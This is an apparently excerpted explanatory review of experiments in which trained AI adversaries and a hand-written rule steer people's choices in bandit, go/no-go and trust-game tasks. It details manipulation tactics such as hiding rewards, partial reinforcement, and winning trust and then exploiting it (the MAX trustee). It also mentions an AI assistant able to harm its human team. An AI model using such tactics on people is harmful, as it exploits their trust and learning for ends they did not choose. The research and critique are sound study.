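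An earlier method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), calculates how the opponent's next update will depend on the shaper's behaviour. It requires the opponent's learning rule and predicts only a short way ahead. Lu and colleagues instead treated the opponent's whole learning process as the environment and trained the shaper in it with ordinary reinforcement learning, much as Dezfouli and colleagues did with the learner model.

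| | Bandit adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues | Shaper of Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | A frozen network that imitates people | The opponent's actual learning algorithm |
| One step | One trial | One whole episode of the game |
| State | Hidden state, trial number, rewards used | Both players' current policies |
| Decision | Which squares would pay | How to play in the next episode |
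| Reward | The learner picks the target | The shaper's own score in the episode |
| Length | 100 trials | 100 updates by the opponent |

Against an ordinary learner, this shaper averaged −0.51 per round and the learner −2.14, which is worse than the learner would have done if both had defected. The shaper first copied the learner's previous move until the learner became cooperative, then alternated between exploiting it and drawing it back into cooperation. LOLA scored only −1.30 against the same kind of learner, despite having a perfect model of how the learner learned. Lu and colleagues suspect this is because LOLA looks just one update ahead. In the toy bandit case, too, the benefit of a well-placed reward comes only in later trials.

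The shaper doesn't always need access to its opponent's internals. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, Lu and colleagues gave it only the record of the previous episode, and it still outscored its opponent. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) did something similar with small language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. Their shaper saw the latest moves and a count of how often each combination of moves had occurred, which was enough to exploit an opponent that updated its weights after every 20 rounds.

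These opponents learn by changing their weights between episodes, whereas the learner model has frozen weights and adapts through its hidden state. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, tested an agent that adapts more like the learner model. They trained a network against many simple opponents until it could adapt to a new one during a single 100-round game. They then froze its weights and trained a second agent to play only against it. The second agent learned to exploit the way the first one adapted and took a larger share of the rewards. When the researchers trained two such exploiters against each other, both became more cooperative. In the bandit task, the learner model was trained only to imitate people, so it can't learn to resist the adversary while the adversary trains.

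Researchers can restart an artificial learner as often as they like, which is the biggest practical difference from steering people. Lu and colleagues gave their shaper a new, randomly initialised opponent every 100 updates and ran thousands of these games in parallel. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) updated an agent of this kind 10,000 times, in one version using 256 fresh runs of the learner per update, or about 2.6 million in total. A person can come to a task for the first time only once. Training the adversary against the learner model avoids this limit, but the model only imitates people.

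Researchers can also restart language models, though each call costs money. In *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the method of Dezfouli and colleagues to four language models, including GPT-4, with the same limit of 25 rewards per option. They recorded 100 or 200 sessions from each model and trained a separate learner model and adversary for each. Without steering, the language models chose the target option 30% to 62% of the time, and the adversaries raised this to between 68% and 95%.

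A rough model of people is sometimes good enough for training an agent to influence them. Balaguer and colleagues trained an agent to share out the proceeds of a common fund, using very simple artificial learners not fitted to any human data. In tests on 236 groups of four people, groups still earned more with the agent than with the standard rules it was compared with, although the researchers discarded 39% of the responses because participants had dropped out. That agent could change how much people gained by contributing, so almost anyone who responds to incentives would move in the intended direction. The bandit adversary controls only when rewards arrive, and choosing good times depends much more on exactly how the person learns.

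## Making people prefer one of two equally rewarded options

Dezfouli and colleagues tested the whole procedure on simulated learners whose learning rule they knew before trying their adversary on people. Both versions of the experiment used 100 trials and 25 rewards per square. They mainly measured bias, the percentage of trials on which the learner chose the target.

### A check on simulated learners

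Dezfouli and colleagues generated sessions from 1,000 Q-learners, using the same parameters as Dan and Loewenstein, and fitted a learner model to them. The adversary they trained on that model produced a bias of 73.8% when tested on the model and 73.4% when tested on real Q-learners. Since the two figures are close, the model must have captured the features of Q-learning that the adversary exploited. The result is similar to the 70% that Dan and Loewenstein got from an adaptive schedule, although they had optimised their schedule for a learner whose equations they knew.

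In the published simulated sessions, the adversary used few rewards in the first half and put them all on the target, which kept the chance of a target choice at around 70% to 80%. Towards the end, it used up the non-target rewards on trials when the learner was more likely than not to choose the target. It also placed target rewards closer together to cancel the effect of any non-target rewards the learner found.

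This works because, in a plain Q-learner, a square whose value starts at zero stays at zero until it gives a reward, so the learner can't come to prefer it before then. With β = 3, as in the earlier worked example, the target's value has to be only about 0.28 to 0.46 higher to keep the chance of choosing it between 70% and 80%. A few well-spaced rewards can maintain that difference, so the adversary can leave most of the non-target rewards for late in the session.

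### The result with people

For the human version, the researchers fitted the learner model to Dan and Loewenstein's records for 484 people. They then recruited 157 others through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and included all 157 in the analysis.

The paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* reports that these people chose the target on 70% of trials on average, significantly above 50% (p < 0.001). The learner model chose it on 76.4% of trials. The researchers suggest that the gap may be partly due to differences between the people in the training data and the people in the test.

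The 70% is the average share of choices that went to the target, and an adversary with no influence would be expected to score about 50%. Participants played for real money, though very little of it. CSIRO's *AI can now learn to manipulate human behaviour*, an article from the Australian science agency where Dezfouli worked, says that the AI "was successful about 70% of the time", which is easy to misread, and wrongly says that participants played for a fake currency.

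An average of 70% doesn't show how many people the adversary steered. Everyone might have chosen the target 70% of the time, or 40% of people might have chosen it every time while the other 60% chose it half the time. *Attractor Inversion* offers some evidence that people differ. It classes 36% of its subjects as resistant and reports that people's baseline choice patterns predict their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. Part of that correlation could be an artefact. If susceptibility means the change from baseline, random error in the baseline measurement would produce a negative correlation by itself, because people who score too low at first will seem to rise more.

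### The adversary's tactics

Dezfouli and colleagues studied how the adversary worked by looking at simulated sessions against the learner model, so the tactics below are ones it used on the model. It probably used similar tactics on people, at least on those who behaved like the model.

The adversary generally put a reward on the target when the learner was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the learner was unlikely to choose that one. In one simulation, it began with consecutive rewards on the target. Once the learner was reliably choosing the target, the adversary started putting rewards on the other square, which used up the budget without the learner noticing.

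The adversary also stopped rewarding the target every time. Psychologists call this partial reinforcement, and the budget makes it unavoidable. Someone who chooses the target 70 times can receive at most 25 rewards for it, so at least 45 of those choices must end with a sad face. After the opening run, leaving out some rewards hardly changed the learner model's chance of choosing the target, so the adversary could save them for when they were needed.

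After the learner chose the non-target option, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often, until the learner chose the target again. The adversary then went back to rewarding the target only some of the time.

People's reactions to losing therefore matter a great deal, and *Attractor Inversion* gives some idea of how much the adversary changes them. For unrewarded choices of one option, the fixed point (the preference that a further loss would leave unchanged) was −0.24 without the adversary and +1.11 with it. If these numbers are the log-odds of choosing that option, they correspond to probabilities of 44% and 75%. On this reading, a steered person who kept losing on that option would still end up preferring it.

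Another simulation showed the adversary exploiting the learner model's habit of alternating. After the model tried the non-target square and got nothing, the adversary put a reward on that square for the next trial, when the model was likely to return to the target. An invented stretch of six trials shows why this is useful:

| Trial | Learner's choice | Where the rewards are | What the learner sees |
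|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-target | Neither square | Sad face |
| 2 | Target | Both squares | Smiley face |
| 3 | Non-target | Neither square | Sad face |
| 4 | Target | Non-target only | Sad face |
| 5 | Non-target | Neither square | Sad face |
| 6 | Target | Both squares | Smiley face |

Over these six trials, the non-target square had three rewards and the target had two. But the learner chose each square three times, and was never rewarded for the non-target square and was rewarded twice for the target. The bias is only 50%, so the adversary gains nothing immediately. It benefits later, because it has three fewer non-target rewards left to hide and the learner now has a worse opinion of the non-target square.

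### Is 50% the right baseline?

The experiment had no control group. The researchers compared the bias with 50%, reasoning that equal numbers of rewards should lead to equal numbers of choices. This is a reasonable baseline if the target is the left square for half the participants and the right square for the other half. If the computer then placed the rewards at random, within the same budget, nothing would distinguish the target from the other square, so the expected bias would be 50% no matter how people learn.

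It isn't clear that the experiment met this condition. The paper says only that the researchers chose the target in advance, and gives the left square as an example. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan's *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* describes changes to the task's code and introduction pages but doesn't mention balancing the sides.

If the target was always on the left, any general preference for the left would count as steering. For example, if unsteered people chose left 55% of the time, the adversary would have added 15 percentage points rather than 20. If they preferred the right, comparing with 50% would understate the adversary's effect. Individual preferences matter less because they cancel out in the average when as many people favour the left as the right.

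A side preference probably doesn't explain most of the result. The adversary built for Q-learners produced a bias of only 58.1% in the learner model of people, compared with 76.4% for the adversary built for people. If both adversaries had the same target, a side preference in the model would have helped both. Most of the effect on the model therefore seems to depend on the timing of the rewards. This is indirect evidence about people, because both tests were simulations.

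The people in the training data could serve as a rough comparison group, since their reward schedules didn't depend on their choices. But the paper doesn't report how often they chose each square, and some of their schedules may have favoured one side by accident or design.

A better experiment would randomly assign new participants to the adversary or to randomly timed rewards. A third group could receive reward schedules that the adversary had produced for other people. If those schedules biased choices just as much, the adversary's reactions to each individual would add little. If the bias fell sharply, most of the adversary's influence would come from predicting what each person was about to do.

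### What "vulnerability" means when people see half the results

Dezfouli and colleagues took the idea of an adversarial vulnerability from research on image recognition, where changes too small for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel a picture. The network has the whole picture, and there is a correct label. Choosing the target more often in the bandit task is not the same kind of error, because both squares have the same number of rewards and people see only half the results.

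Preferring the target can be quite reasonable. Suppose someone has tried the target 15 times and won 5 times, and has tried the other square 6 times and won nothing. They assume that each square has a fixed chance of paying and that, before any evidence, every chance from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The standard Bayesian estimates are then (5 + 1)/(15 + 2), or 35%, for the target and (0 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 12.5%, for the other square. Given what they have seen, it makes sense to choose the target on the next trial. They are wrong about the other square because the adversary controlled the evidence.

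That mistake can also last, because people who underrate an option mostly avoid it and so get few chances to find out they were wrong. People who overrate an option soon find out because they keep choosing it.

Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem entered a hand-written rule in a competition organised by Dan and Loewenstein, in which real people did the same task. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025) analyses the 262 participants who faced this rule, which produced a bias of 69.8%. As people chose the non-target option less, the rule could place more of its rewards on trials where they chose the target, which made the non-target option look even worse when they did try it. The paper's averages imply that the target gave a reward on roughly 27% of the occasions when people chose it and the other option on roughly 21%, although the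 true rate was 25% for both. People therefore chose the target more than twice as often as the other option after experiencing a fairly small difference in rewards.

Dezfouli and colleagues write that an adversary can lead the learner model to "irrational and suboptimal actions". People's choices in the bandit experiment may well have been suboptimal, meaning that people could have won more, but the experiment doesn't show that they reasoned badly from what they saw.

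It is hard to say how much more. A person who always chose either square would win exactly 25 cents, and someone who flipped a coin would average the same amount. So moving a person from no preference to preferring the target doesn't have to cost them anything. The loss is relative to what they could have won by finding rewards on both sides.

In the competition, people facing the hand-written rule won about 25.4 rewards on average, no better than chance. Those who chose the target between 40% and 60% of the time won 28, while the rest won 24.6. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues attribute this gap to the bias, but part of it may arise because people who happened to find rewards on both sides had good reason to keep trying both. Even if the bias caused the whole gap, it cost people only about three cents, so they had little reason to think hard about whether the neglected square had improved.

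The competition's participants also did not know that both options had the same number of rewards. Someone who knew this and had won nothing from one square in the first half might expect it to give rewards more often in the second half. They would be right against the adversary trained on Q-learners, which put no rewards there early on. They could be less sure against the adversary trained on people, because it might already have put many of that square's rewards on trials when they chose the other one.

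The adversary also depends on people being predictable, because it can hide a reward only if it can predict fairly well which square the person will choose next. Someone who flipped a coin on every trial would find half of the non-target rewards on average, wherever the adversary put them.

Showing people the reward each square would have given after every choice would help test how much of the steering depends on missing information. Dan and Loewenstein mention this full feedback as a possible extension of the task. The adversary could no longer hide non-target rewards, but it could still exploit the order of rewards, for example if people gave too much weight to recent ones. If the bias dropped to nearly 50%, that would suggest the steering had relied mainly on hidden information, while a bias still near 70% would strengthen the case that the adversary had found a weakness in how people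 learn.

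## Can a simple rule steer people as well?

A rule that two PhD students wrote by hand steered people about as well as the adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues, without using a neural network. The students based it on a hunch about what people find satisfying. They entered it in Dan and Loewenstein's competition, which was meant to test whether psychological intuition or mathematical models work better for influencing choices.

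### Choice architecture and choice engineering

The economist Richard Thaler coined the term choice architecture for using insights from behavioural economics to influence choices without changing what the options are objectively worth. One example is making organ donation the default, so that people must act to opt out. A choice architect works from qualitative principles, such as "people stick with the default" or "first impressions last". Choice engineering is Dan and Loewenstein's term for shaping choices with a quantitative model. An architect may know that early rewards matter, but only an engineer has an estimate of how much, and can use it to compare two reward schedules before trying either on anyone.

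Dan and Loewenstein illustrated the difference with a simulated Q-learner. Their imaginary architect relies on the primacy effect, the strong influence of early experiences, and puts all the target rewards at the start of the session and all the non-target rewards at the end. Their engineer searches for the schedule that works best on a model of the learner. They found these biases:

| How the schedule was designed | Fixed in advance | Reacts to choices |
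|---|---|---|
| Primacy effect | 55% | – |
| Optimised for Q-learning | 64% | 70% |
| Optimised for CATIE | 53% | 52% |

The primacy schedule has so little effect because the target loses most of its early gain at the end. For example, a long run of rewards raises the chance that the Q-learner from the earlier examples (α = 0.5, β = 3) chooses the target to about 95%, but four unrewarded choices of the target lower it to 55%, and the middle 50 trials have no rewards. Over the last 25 trials, the other square gives a reward every time, so the learner soon switches to it and stays there.

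The schedules optimised for CATIE, the hand-written model of trends and recurring patterns, did worse than the architect's simple schedule because CATIE doesn't describe a Q-learner. Similarly, the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues had trained for people produced a bias of only 55.2% when they ran it against a learner model of Q-learners. An engineer therefore needs an accurate model, and simulations can't show which model is accurate for people.

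### The competition

The Choice Engineering Competition used the bandit task with its usual budget constraint and had separate tracks for static and dynamic schedules. Entrants had to explain briefly whether they had used a quantitative model or qualitative principles.

The organisers recruited 3,521 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each to one entry. They used a method called successive rejects, which gives more participants to the entries doing best so far. The statistics that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report imply that about 600 people faced the top fixed schedule.

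The competition randomly assigned people to entries, so the people who faced one entry can be compared with those who faced the others. This is an advantage over the experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues, which had no control group.

### How the hand-written rule works

The two students, Haran Shani-Narkiss and Oren Amsalem, called their rule RaCaS, for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick". According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of them, the idea came from informally testing their fixed schedules on colleagues, who kept making remarks like "I think I've figured out the logic". The students began to suspect that people enjoyed being able to predict the rewards as well as receiving them.

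The rule is based on three assumptions: people find it rewarding to discover a regular pattern and follow it, they dislike losing it, and they test a hunch by looking for confirmation. Someone who thinks every third click earns a reward will therefore keep clicking on the same side to see if the next reward comes when expected.

RaCaS gives the target a pattern like this and changes it as the session goes on:

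| Stage | Trials | Which choices of the target pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–11 | Every second |
| 1 | 12–25 | Every third |
| 2 | 26–40 | Every fourth |
| 3 | 41–60 | Every fifth |
| 4 | 61–80 | Every fourth |
| 5 | 81–100 | Every third |

The early rewards come quickly, which helps people notice a pattern. The gaps then grow, which saves rewards and gives people something new to work out. On this timetable, someone who always chose the target would use up its 25 rewards at around trial 90.

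The "stick" is that the pattern stops if the participant tries the other square, and restarts only once they have settled back on the target. To help participants who are getting discouraged, after ten unrewarded clicks in a row RaCaS switches to a simpler pattern in which rewards are easier to get.

The rule must also use up 25 non-target rewards. It places none at first, then places them on trials when a target reward is due and the participant has been choosing the target steadily. Any left over go on the final trials.

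This would be a bad place to hide the non-target reward if people were Q-learners. In stage 2, every fourth choice of the target is rewarded. A Q-learner with the same settings as before, which has never found a reward on the other square, has about an 83% chance of choosing the target just after a reward, but only 55% after three losses. The next target reward is due at that point, so the learner would have a 45% chance of finding the non-target reward instead. A person who has noticed the pattern expects to win after three losses, so they are especially unlikely to switch to the other square then.

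### How well it worked

Shani-Narkiss and Amsalem entered two slightly different versions of RaCaS, which produced biases of 70.4% and 69.2%, not significantly different. Their overall average of 69.8% was higher than that of any other entry in either track. RaCaS beat the top fixed schedule by between 2 and 8 percentage points, which puts that schedule at about 65%.

The standardised effect size (the average shift away from 50%, divided by the standard deviation between people) was 1.16. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues contrast this with a meta-analysis of nudges, which found an average effect of only 0.04 after correcting for publication bias. The comparison is a little unfair, because participants in the bandit task had no reason to care which square they clicked, whereas a nudge in a canteen or a pension plan has to overcome existing habits and preferences.

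It is also unclear how much of the effect came from regularity. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues did not vary regularity separately, and they acknowledge that a feeling of control or less uncertainty about the target may have attracted people. People chose the target faster than the other square, and this difference in speed was related to the strength of their bias, but it could reflect either habit or confidence in the pattern.

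RaCaS may instead have done well mainly because it could react to people. The same team's best fixed schedule, which put target rewards early and tried to hide non-target rewards just after people had won on the target, reached about 64%. The gain from there to RaCaS's 69.8% nearly matches the gain from 64% to 70% in Dan and Loewenstein's simulations of Q-learners, which have no preference for patterns. But RaCaS also did better than the other adaptive entries, so being able to react was not enough by itself.

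A direct test would compare RaCaS with a version that gives the target the same number of rewards, but after an unpredictable number of clicks. If the bias stayed near 70%, the pattern would have contributed little to it.

### What it cost people to be steered

People who faced RaCaS won about 25 rewards, which is chance level. Among people who faced the other entries, those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 30.6 on average, and the rest won 28.6. So facing RaCaS rather than a typical entry cost people at least three cents. Because the organisers assigned people to entries at random, this is better evidence of a cost than the earlier comparison between more and less biased people within the RaCaS group.

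The other entries probably left people more to learn. To win more than 25 rewards on average, a person has to follow the rewards as they move between the squares, and many schedules make this possible. Under the architect's primacy schedule, for example, someone who stayed with the target for the first 25 trials and switched to the other square before the last 25 could win nearly 50.

RaCaS also has a pattern that people can learn, but they gain nothing by learning it. Someone who works it out perfectly and always chooses the target still can't win more than 25 rewards. Switching when a reward is due doesn't help either, since the non-target reward on that trial replaces the target reward they would have won. Switching could help at the end of the session, when there were often plenty of non-target rewards left. People who were still willing to explore found some of them, but the most strongly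 biased people rarely explored.

The cost was hard for participants to notice, because they were making correct predictions and collecting rewards on schedule.

### Did models or intuition win?

According to the organisers' announcement, Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the most effective schedule was instead built on CATIE and significantly outperformed schedules based on Q-learning or intuition alone. The announcement presents this as evidence that mathematical models can influence people more effectively than psychological intuition can.

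The two claims are compatible if the organisers meant fixed schedules only. If both covered the whole competition, they would contradict each other, because RaCaS came from intuition and had the highest bias. The announcement doesn't mention the two tracks, but the rules had the organisers judge them separately, and Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe the organisers' 2023 write-up as covering the static track. On this reading, the CATIE schedule had the highest bias among fixed schedules, at about 65%, and RaCaS beat it by roughly five points.

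That comparison doesn't settle the argument in favour of intuition, because RaCaS, unlike a fixed schedule, could react to people. A fairer comparison would use an adaptive schedule built on CATIE.

Even among fixed schedules, the models' lead looks small. *Behind RaCaS* reports that its team's fixed schedule, at about 64%, did not differ significantly from the track's winner. The organisers may have compared the CATIE schedule with the intuitive ones as a group, in which case both statements can be true. A model would then be a safer choice than a typical person's intuition, though the best intuitive schedule came within about a percentage point of the best model's.

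The two approaches may have exploited the same tendency. *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect*, the paper behind CATIE, explains people's choices partly by their efforts to find patterns. Under CATIE's contingent average rule, a simulated person who had just lost three times on the target would look back at what had followed three losses before. With RaCaS in stage 2, that would usually be a reward, so they would choose the target again. Plain Q-learning has no such rule, which may be one reason schedules based on it did worse on people.

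### RaCaS and the learned adversary

Nobody has run RaCaS and the adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues against each other in one experiment. The conditions were very similar, though. Dezfouli and colleagues adapted the competition's own code and used the same recruitment platform and rates of pay. The results line up like this:

| Design | Based on | Reacts to choices? | Bias in people |
|---|---|---|---|
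| RaCaS team's fixed schedule | Intuition | No | About 64% |
| Top fixed schedule | Apparently CATIE | No | About 65% |
| RaCaS | Intuition | Yes | 69.8% |
| Learned adversary | Recurrent network | Yes | 70% |

The difference between 69.8% and 70% is too small to be meaningful. An effect size of 1.16 implies that individual biases under RaCaS had a standard deviation of about 17 points. If people varied as much under the learned adversary, the uncertainty in the comparison would be more than three points in either direction, even before allowing for differences between the two groups of participants. Either method could be somewhat better without these experiments revealing it, but the learned adversary is unlikely to have an advantage as large as ten points.

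In this task, the recurrent network seems to have added little or no influence over people. The larger gap in the table is between the schedules that react to each person's choices and those that don't. Someone who wanted to steer people in a setting this simple would gain more from seeing their choices as they happen than from a better model of how they learn.

This evidence is not enough to dismiss learned models. RaCaS was the best of many competition entries, whereas Dezfouli and colleagues tested only one version of their learned adversary on people in this task, the one that reached 70%. Their procedure also needed no insight into psychology, because the adversary found its tactics through training. Shani-Narkiss and Amsalem had to think of their tactics, test them on colleagues and write code for the awkward cases.

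The two methods also differ in how they treat someone who strays. In simulations, the learned adversary briefly gave more rewards on the target to bring the learner back. RaCaS interrupts the pattern until the person returns. These tactics are nearly opposite, yet the overall bias was about the same, so there may be several good ways to steer people in this task. A combination might do better than either. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound, because they chose many details arbitrarily and better reward patterns probably exist.

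A designer could search for those patterns by testing different lengths for RaCaS's stages on a learner model. The rule would stay readable, and the model would replace some of the trial and error. This would work only if the model had learned how people respond to regular patterns, but its training records came from fixed schedules, in which people could rarely have experienced a pattern that depended on their own clicks.

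The strongest argument for learned models is that the same method can be reused for different tasks. RaCaS is a rule for assigning a budget of rewards to two squares. It can't determine when to show a rare shape to someone who is pressing a key, or how much money to return to an investor. Dezfouli and colleagues used the same general method for both problems, changing the records, the adversary's options and the adversarial reward.

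## Inducing mistakes and exploiting trust

Dezfouli and colleagues also tested their method on two tasks very different from choosing between equal options. In one, the adversary arranged shapes on a screen so that people made more mistakes. In the other, it played a money game with people, trying either to earn more for itself or to make both players earn the same. It succeeded each time, but one of these effects may not involve changing people.

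### More mistakes from the same shapes

In the go/no-go task, people press the space bar for a go shape, such as an orange circle, and don't press it for a no-go shape, such as a blue triangle. Of the 350 shapes, 315 are go shapes and 35 are no-go shapes. (One sentence in the paper mistakenly gives 90% as the share of no-go trials.) The right response to each shape never changes, and people's pay doesn't depend on how well they do. The open-loop adversary can change only the order of the shapes.

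Dezfouli and colleagues trained the learner model on data from 770 people who saw the no-go shapes at random points, then tested the adversary on 139 others. Those facing the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random (p < 0.001). The comparison group was apparently the 770 people in the training data, so the researchers did not assign people to the two conditions at random.

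The 2.2 extra errors are a 23% increase, but they raise the error rate over all trials only from 2.7% to 3.3%. If all the errors were presses on no-go shapes, the error rate for those shapes rose from 27% to 33%. The researchers admit that the effect may seem modest but argue that any significant change is an achievement in such a stripped-down task. That seems fair, given that the adversary couldn't see the person or add any no-go shapes.

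### Why the no-go shapes come late, but not all at the end

The adversary put more no-go shapes towards the end of the session. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest it did this because people in the training data made more mistakes on no-go shapes as the session went on.

Tiredness could explain some of that increase. In *Extended Cognitive Load Induces Fast Neural Responses Leading to Commission Errors* (Taddeini, Avvenuti and colleagues, 2025), 25 adults did 45-minute blocks of tasks that required self-control, such as keeping a straight face during funny videos. Afterwards, they wrongly pressed the key more often in a go/no-go task, and some of their responses became very fast and automatic. After easier versions of the same tasks, they missed more go shapes. But 350 quick trials take far less than 45 minutes, so a growing habit of pressing may matter more than tiredness.

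Even if people make more mistakes late in the session, saving all 35 no-go shapes for the end would probably backfire, since people make these mistakes partly because no-go shapes are rare. In *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task*, Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2016) gave students four versions of a similar task, in which 50%, 65%, 80% or 95% of the pictures were go pictures. The more go pictures there were, the faster the students pressed and the more often they pressed wrongly.

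Wilson and colleagues explain this by proposing that people either press as soon as anything appears or check what it is first. A quick correct press encourages them to press without checking, while a wrong press encourages them to check. After a long run of go shapes, many people would therefore press by mistake at the first no-go shape, but a cluster of no-go shapes would soon make them careful.

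Bunching no-go trials together can greatly reduce the number of mistakes people make. In *Adaptive Strategies for the Elderly in Inhibiting Irrelevant and Conflict No-Go Trials*, people wrongly pressed on 16.5% of no-go trials when 20% of trials were no-go, but on only 4.1% when half were. Suppose the adversary put all 35 no-go shapes among the last 70 trials, so that half of those trials were no-go. People would make 1.4 wrong presses in the whole session at the 4.1% rate, compared with 5.8 at the 16.5% rate. These rates come from a different task, but a difference this large could easily outweigh the benefit of waiting until people are less careful.

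The learner model could have picked up some of this from random sequences, which contain small clusters by chance. On average, one no-go shape directly follows another about three times per session, so the records of 770 people include roughly 2,600 examples.

### Leaving out people who made too many errors

The analysis included only people who made fewer than 32 errors. Dezfouli and colleagues apparently chose this limit to keep the best three quarters of the people who saw a random order, and then applied the same limit to those who faced the adversary.

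A rule like this makes sense because someone who presses the key for every shape makes exactly 35 errors whatever the order, so their data can't show whether the adversary works. But the rule also selects people by what the adversary is trained to change.

Suppose four people would make 5, 10, 15 and 30 errors with a random order, an average of 15. The adversary causes each of them to make three more, for totals of 8, 13, 18 and 33. The rule now removes the last person, and the other three average 13. The adversary therefore appears to have reduced errors, even though everyone made more of them.

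The distortion in the real experiment must be smaller than this, but it probably goes in the same direction, so the adversary may have caused more than 2.2 extra errors per person. It could also have caused fewer. If the new order reduced some very careless people's errors from 40 to 30, they would enter the analysis and raise the average. It would help to know what share of the adversary's group the rule removed. A share well above a quarter would suggest that the adversary had pushed people over the limit. A better rule would use practice trials to remove careless people before the adversary could affect them.

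### Winning trust in order to exploit it

In each of the trust game's ten rounds, a person invests up to 20 units, worth a cent each. The adversary, as trustee, receives three times the investment and repays between 0% and 100% of that sum, in steps of 25%. If the investment is I and the repayment is R, the two players earn:

Investor: 20 − I + R

Trustee: 3I − R

The investor profits only if the trustee returns more than a third of the tripled sum, as *(Re)building Cooperation* notes. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), investors in trust games hand over about half of their money on average, and human trustees return about 37% of the gains, so someone who invests 10 units would get back about 11.

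Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the learner model to 232 people whose trustee picked one of the five repayments at random. (In another slip, the paper calls the random player the investor. Zhang and colleagues correct this when they describe the data.) These people generally invested more after a larger repayment. The random trustee was also rather generous, returning on average half of the tripled sum, or 15 units for an investment of 10.

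The MAX adversary, which the researchers trained to earn as much as possible for itself, should repay only if doing so increases later investments. Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015) prove in *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange* that a trustee gains nothing by planning ahead if it assumes that repayments can't change what the investor will do. The MAX adversary could plan because the learner model captured how people react to repayments.

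When someone invested only about 4 units in an early round, MAX repaid up to 75%, or 9 of the 12 units it received. The investor finished that round with 25 units and MAX with 3. Researchers call this coaxing, which *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction* describes as repaying substantially more than the fair split when small investments show that trust is low. Hula and colleagues distinguish coaxing to cooperation from coaxing to exploitation. MAX did the latter, since it later cut its repayments sharply and repaid nothing in the last round.

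People often behave differently. Hula and colleagues note that many human trustees split the money evenly even in the last round, when they have nothing more to gain. They model this by assuming that trustees feel guilty about being ahead:

Trustee's satisfaction = own earnings − α × (amount by which the trustee is ahead)

When the trustee is ahead, each unit it repays costs it one unit but narrows the gap by two, because the investor gains that unit. A trustee with an α above 0.5 therefore prefers to keep repaying until the two are equal. MAX has an α of zero, so an investor who expects a partner that dislikes being ahead will trust it for too long.

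In the test on 209 people, MAX earned significantly more than the random trustee had. Zhang and colleagues put its average at 273 units over the ten rounds. If I is the total an investor sent and R is the total MAX returned, then 3I − R = 273, and the investor's total of 200 − I + R equals 2I − 73. People facing MAX therefore did better than the 200 units they would have kept by never investing only if they invested more than about 13.7 units per round. At an average of 12, they would have finished with 167 units, 33 cents less than if they had never invested.

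The random trustee is a weak comparison, since almost any plan for keeping more than half of the money might beat it. Typical human behaviour is a somewhat stronger comparison. An investor who always handed over 10 units and got back 37% of the tripled sum would leave the trustee with 189 units, well below 273. But those averages come from other experiments, and the researchers did not test MAX against a simple exploitative rule, such as repaying half for five rounds and nothing afterwards. Such a rule might do quite well. In the trivia game of Musaffar and colleagues, a simple formula based on psychology predicted people's trust almost as well as a neural network, and the AI assistant could harm the team using either one.

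### Making both players earn the same

The FAIR adversary had to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. For example, if the investor invests 10 units and keeps 10, the trustee receives 30. If the trustee then returns 10, both end the round with 20.

In general, the two earn the same when 20 − I + R = 3I − R, which gives R = 2I − 10:

| Investment | Tripled sum | Repayment that equalises | Each player earns |
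|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | −2 (impossible) | – |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 8 | 24 | 6 (25%) | 18 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 (33%) | 20 |
| 20 | 60 | 30 (50%) | 30 |

If someone invests less than 5 units, the required repayment is negative. At 4 units, the investor keeps 16 and the trustee receives 12, so the investor is ahead even if the trustee returns nothing, and any repayment widens the gap.

The adversary's limited options also prevent it from returning exactly a third. With an investment of 10, repaying 25% leaves it 5 units ahead and repaying 50% leaves it 10 units behind, so it can balance the totals by repaying 25% twice and 50% once, an average of 33%. Dezfouli and colleagues report that it returned around 30% of investments of this size.

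When a person invested very little, FAIR could also catch up in later rounds. Suppose a person invests nothing in one round and ends it 20 units ahead. If they invest 10 in a later round and get nothing back, the adversary earns 30 and they earn 10, which makes the totals equal. But keeping everything would discourage later investments, so FAIR made high repayments in early rounds with small investments, as MAX did, even though this put it further behind. It later made its repayments proportional to the investments.

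This worked with the 155 people who played against it. The final gap between the players was significantly smaller than with MAX or the random trustee, and people invested more as the rounds went on. Zhang and colleagues call the outcome a win-win, because both sides earned a lot and people kept investing even as the repayment rate fell after the third round.

The adversarial reward didn't require that outcome, though. If someone invested 5 units every round and FAIR never repaid anything, both players would finish with 150. FAIR would get a perfect score, and the investor would be 50 units worse off than if they had never invested. When both players earn the same amount in every round, each earns 10 + I per round, where I is the investment, so investors gain from taking part only if they invest more than 10 units on average. FAIR seems to have been good for people partly because it needed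 larger investments to catch up with cautious investors.

### Preferences, errors and trust

CSIRO's *AIs influence on human decision making* (2021), a news release about the research, describes the machine in all three experiments as learning from participants' responses and then targeting vulnerabilities in their decision-making. This fits the bandit task and the trust game reasonably well, if it includes learning from earlier participants. It fits the go/no-go task less well, because the adversary had no access to the responses of the people it was trying to influence.

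In the bandit task, the adversary changed which square people preferred by controlling the evidence they saw. In the trust game, it controlled how people's partner treated them, and so changed how much money they were willing to risk. In both tasks, people learned from the results of their choices, and the adversary used what they had learned.

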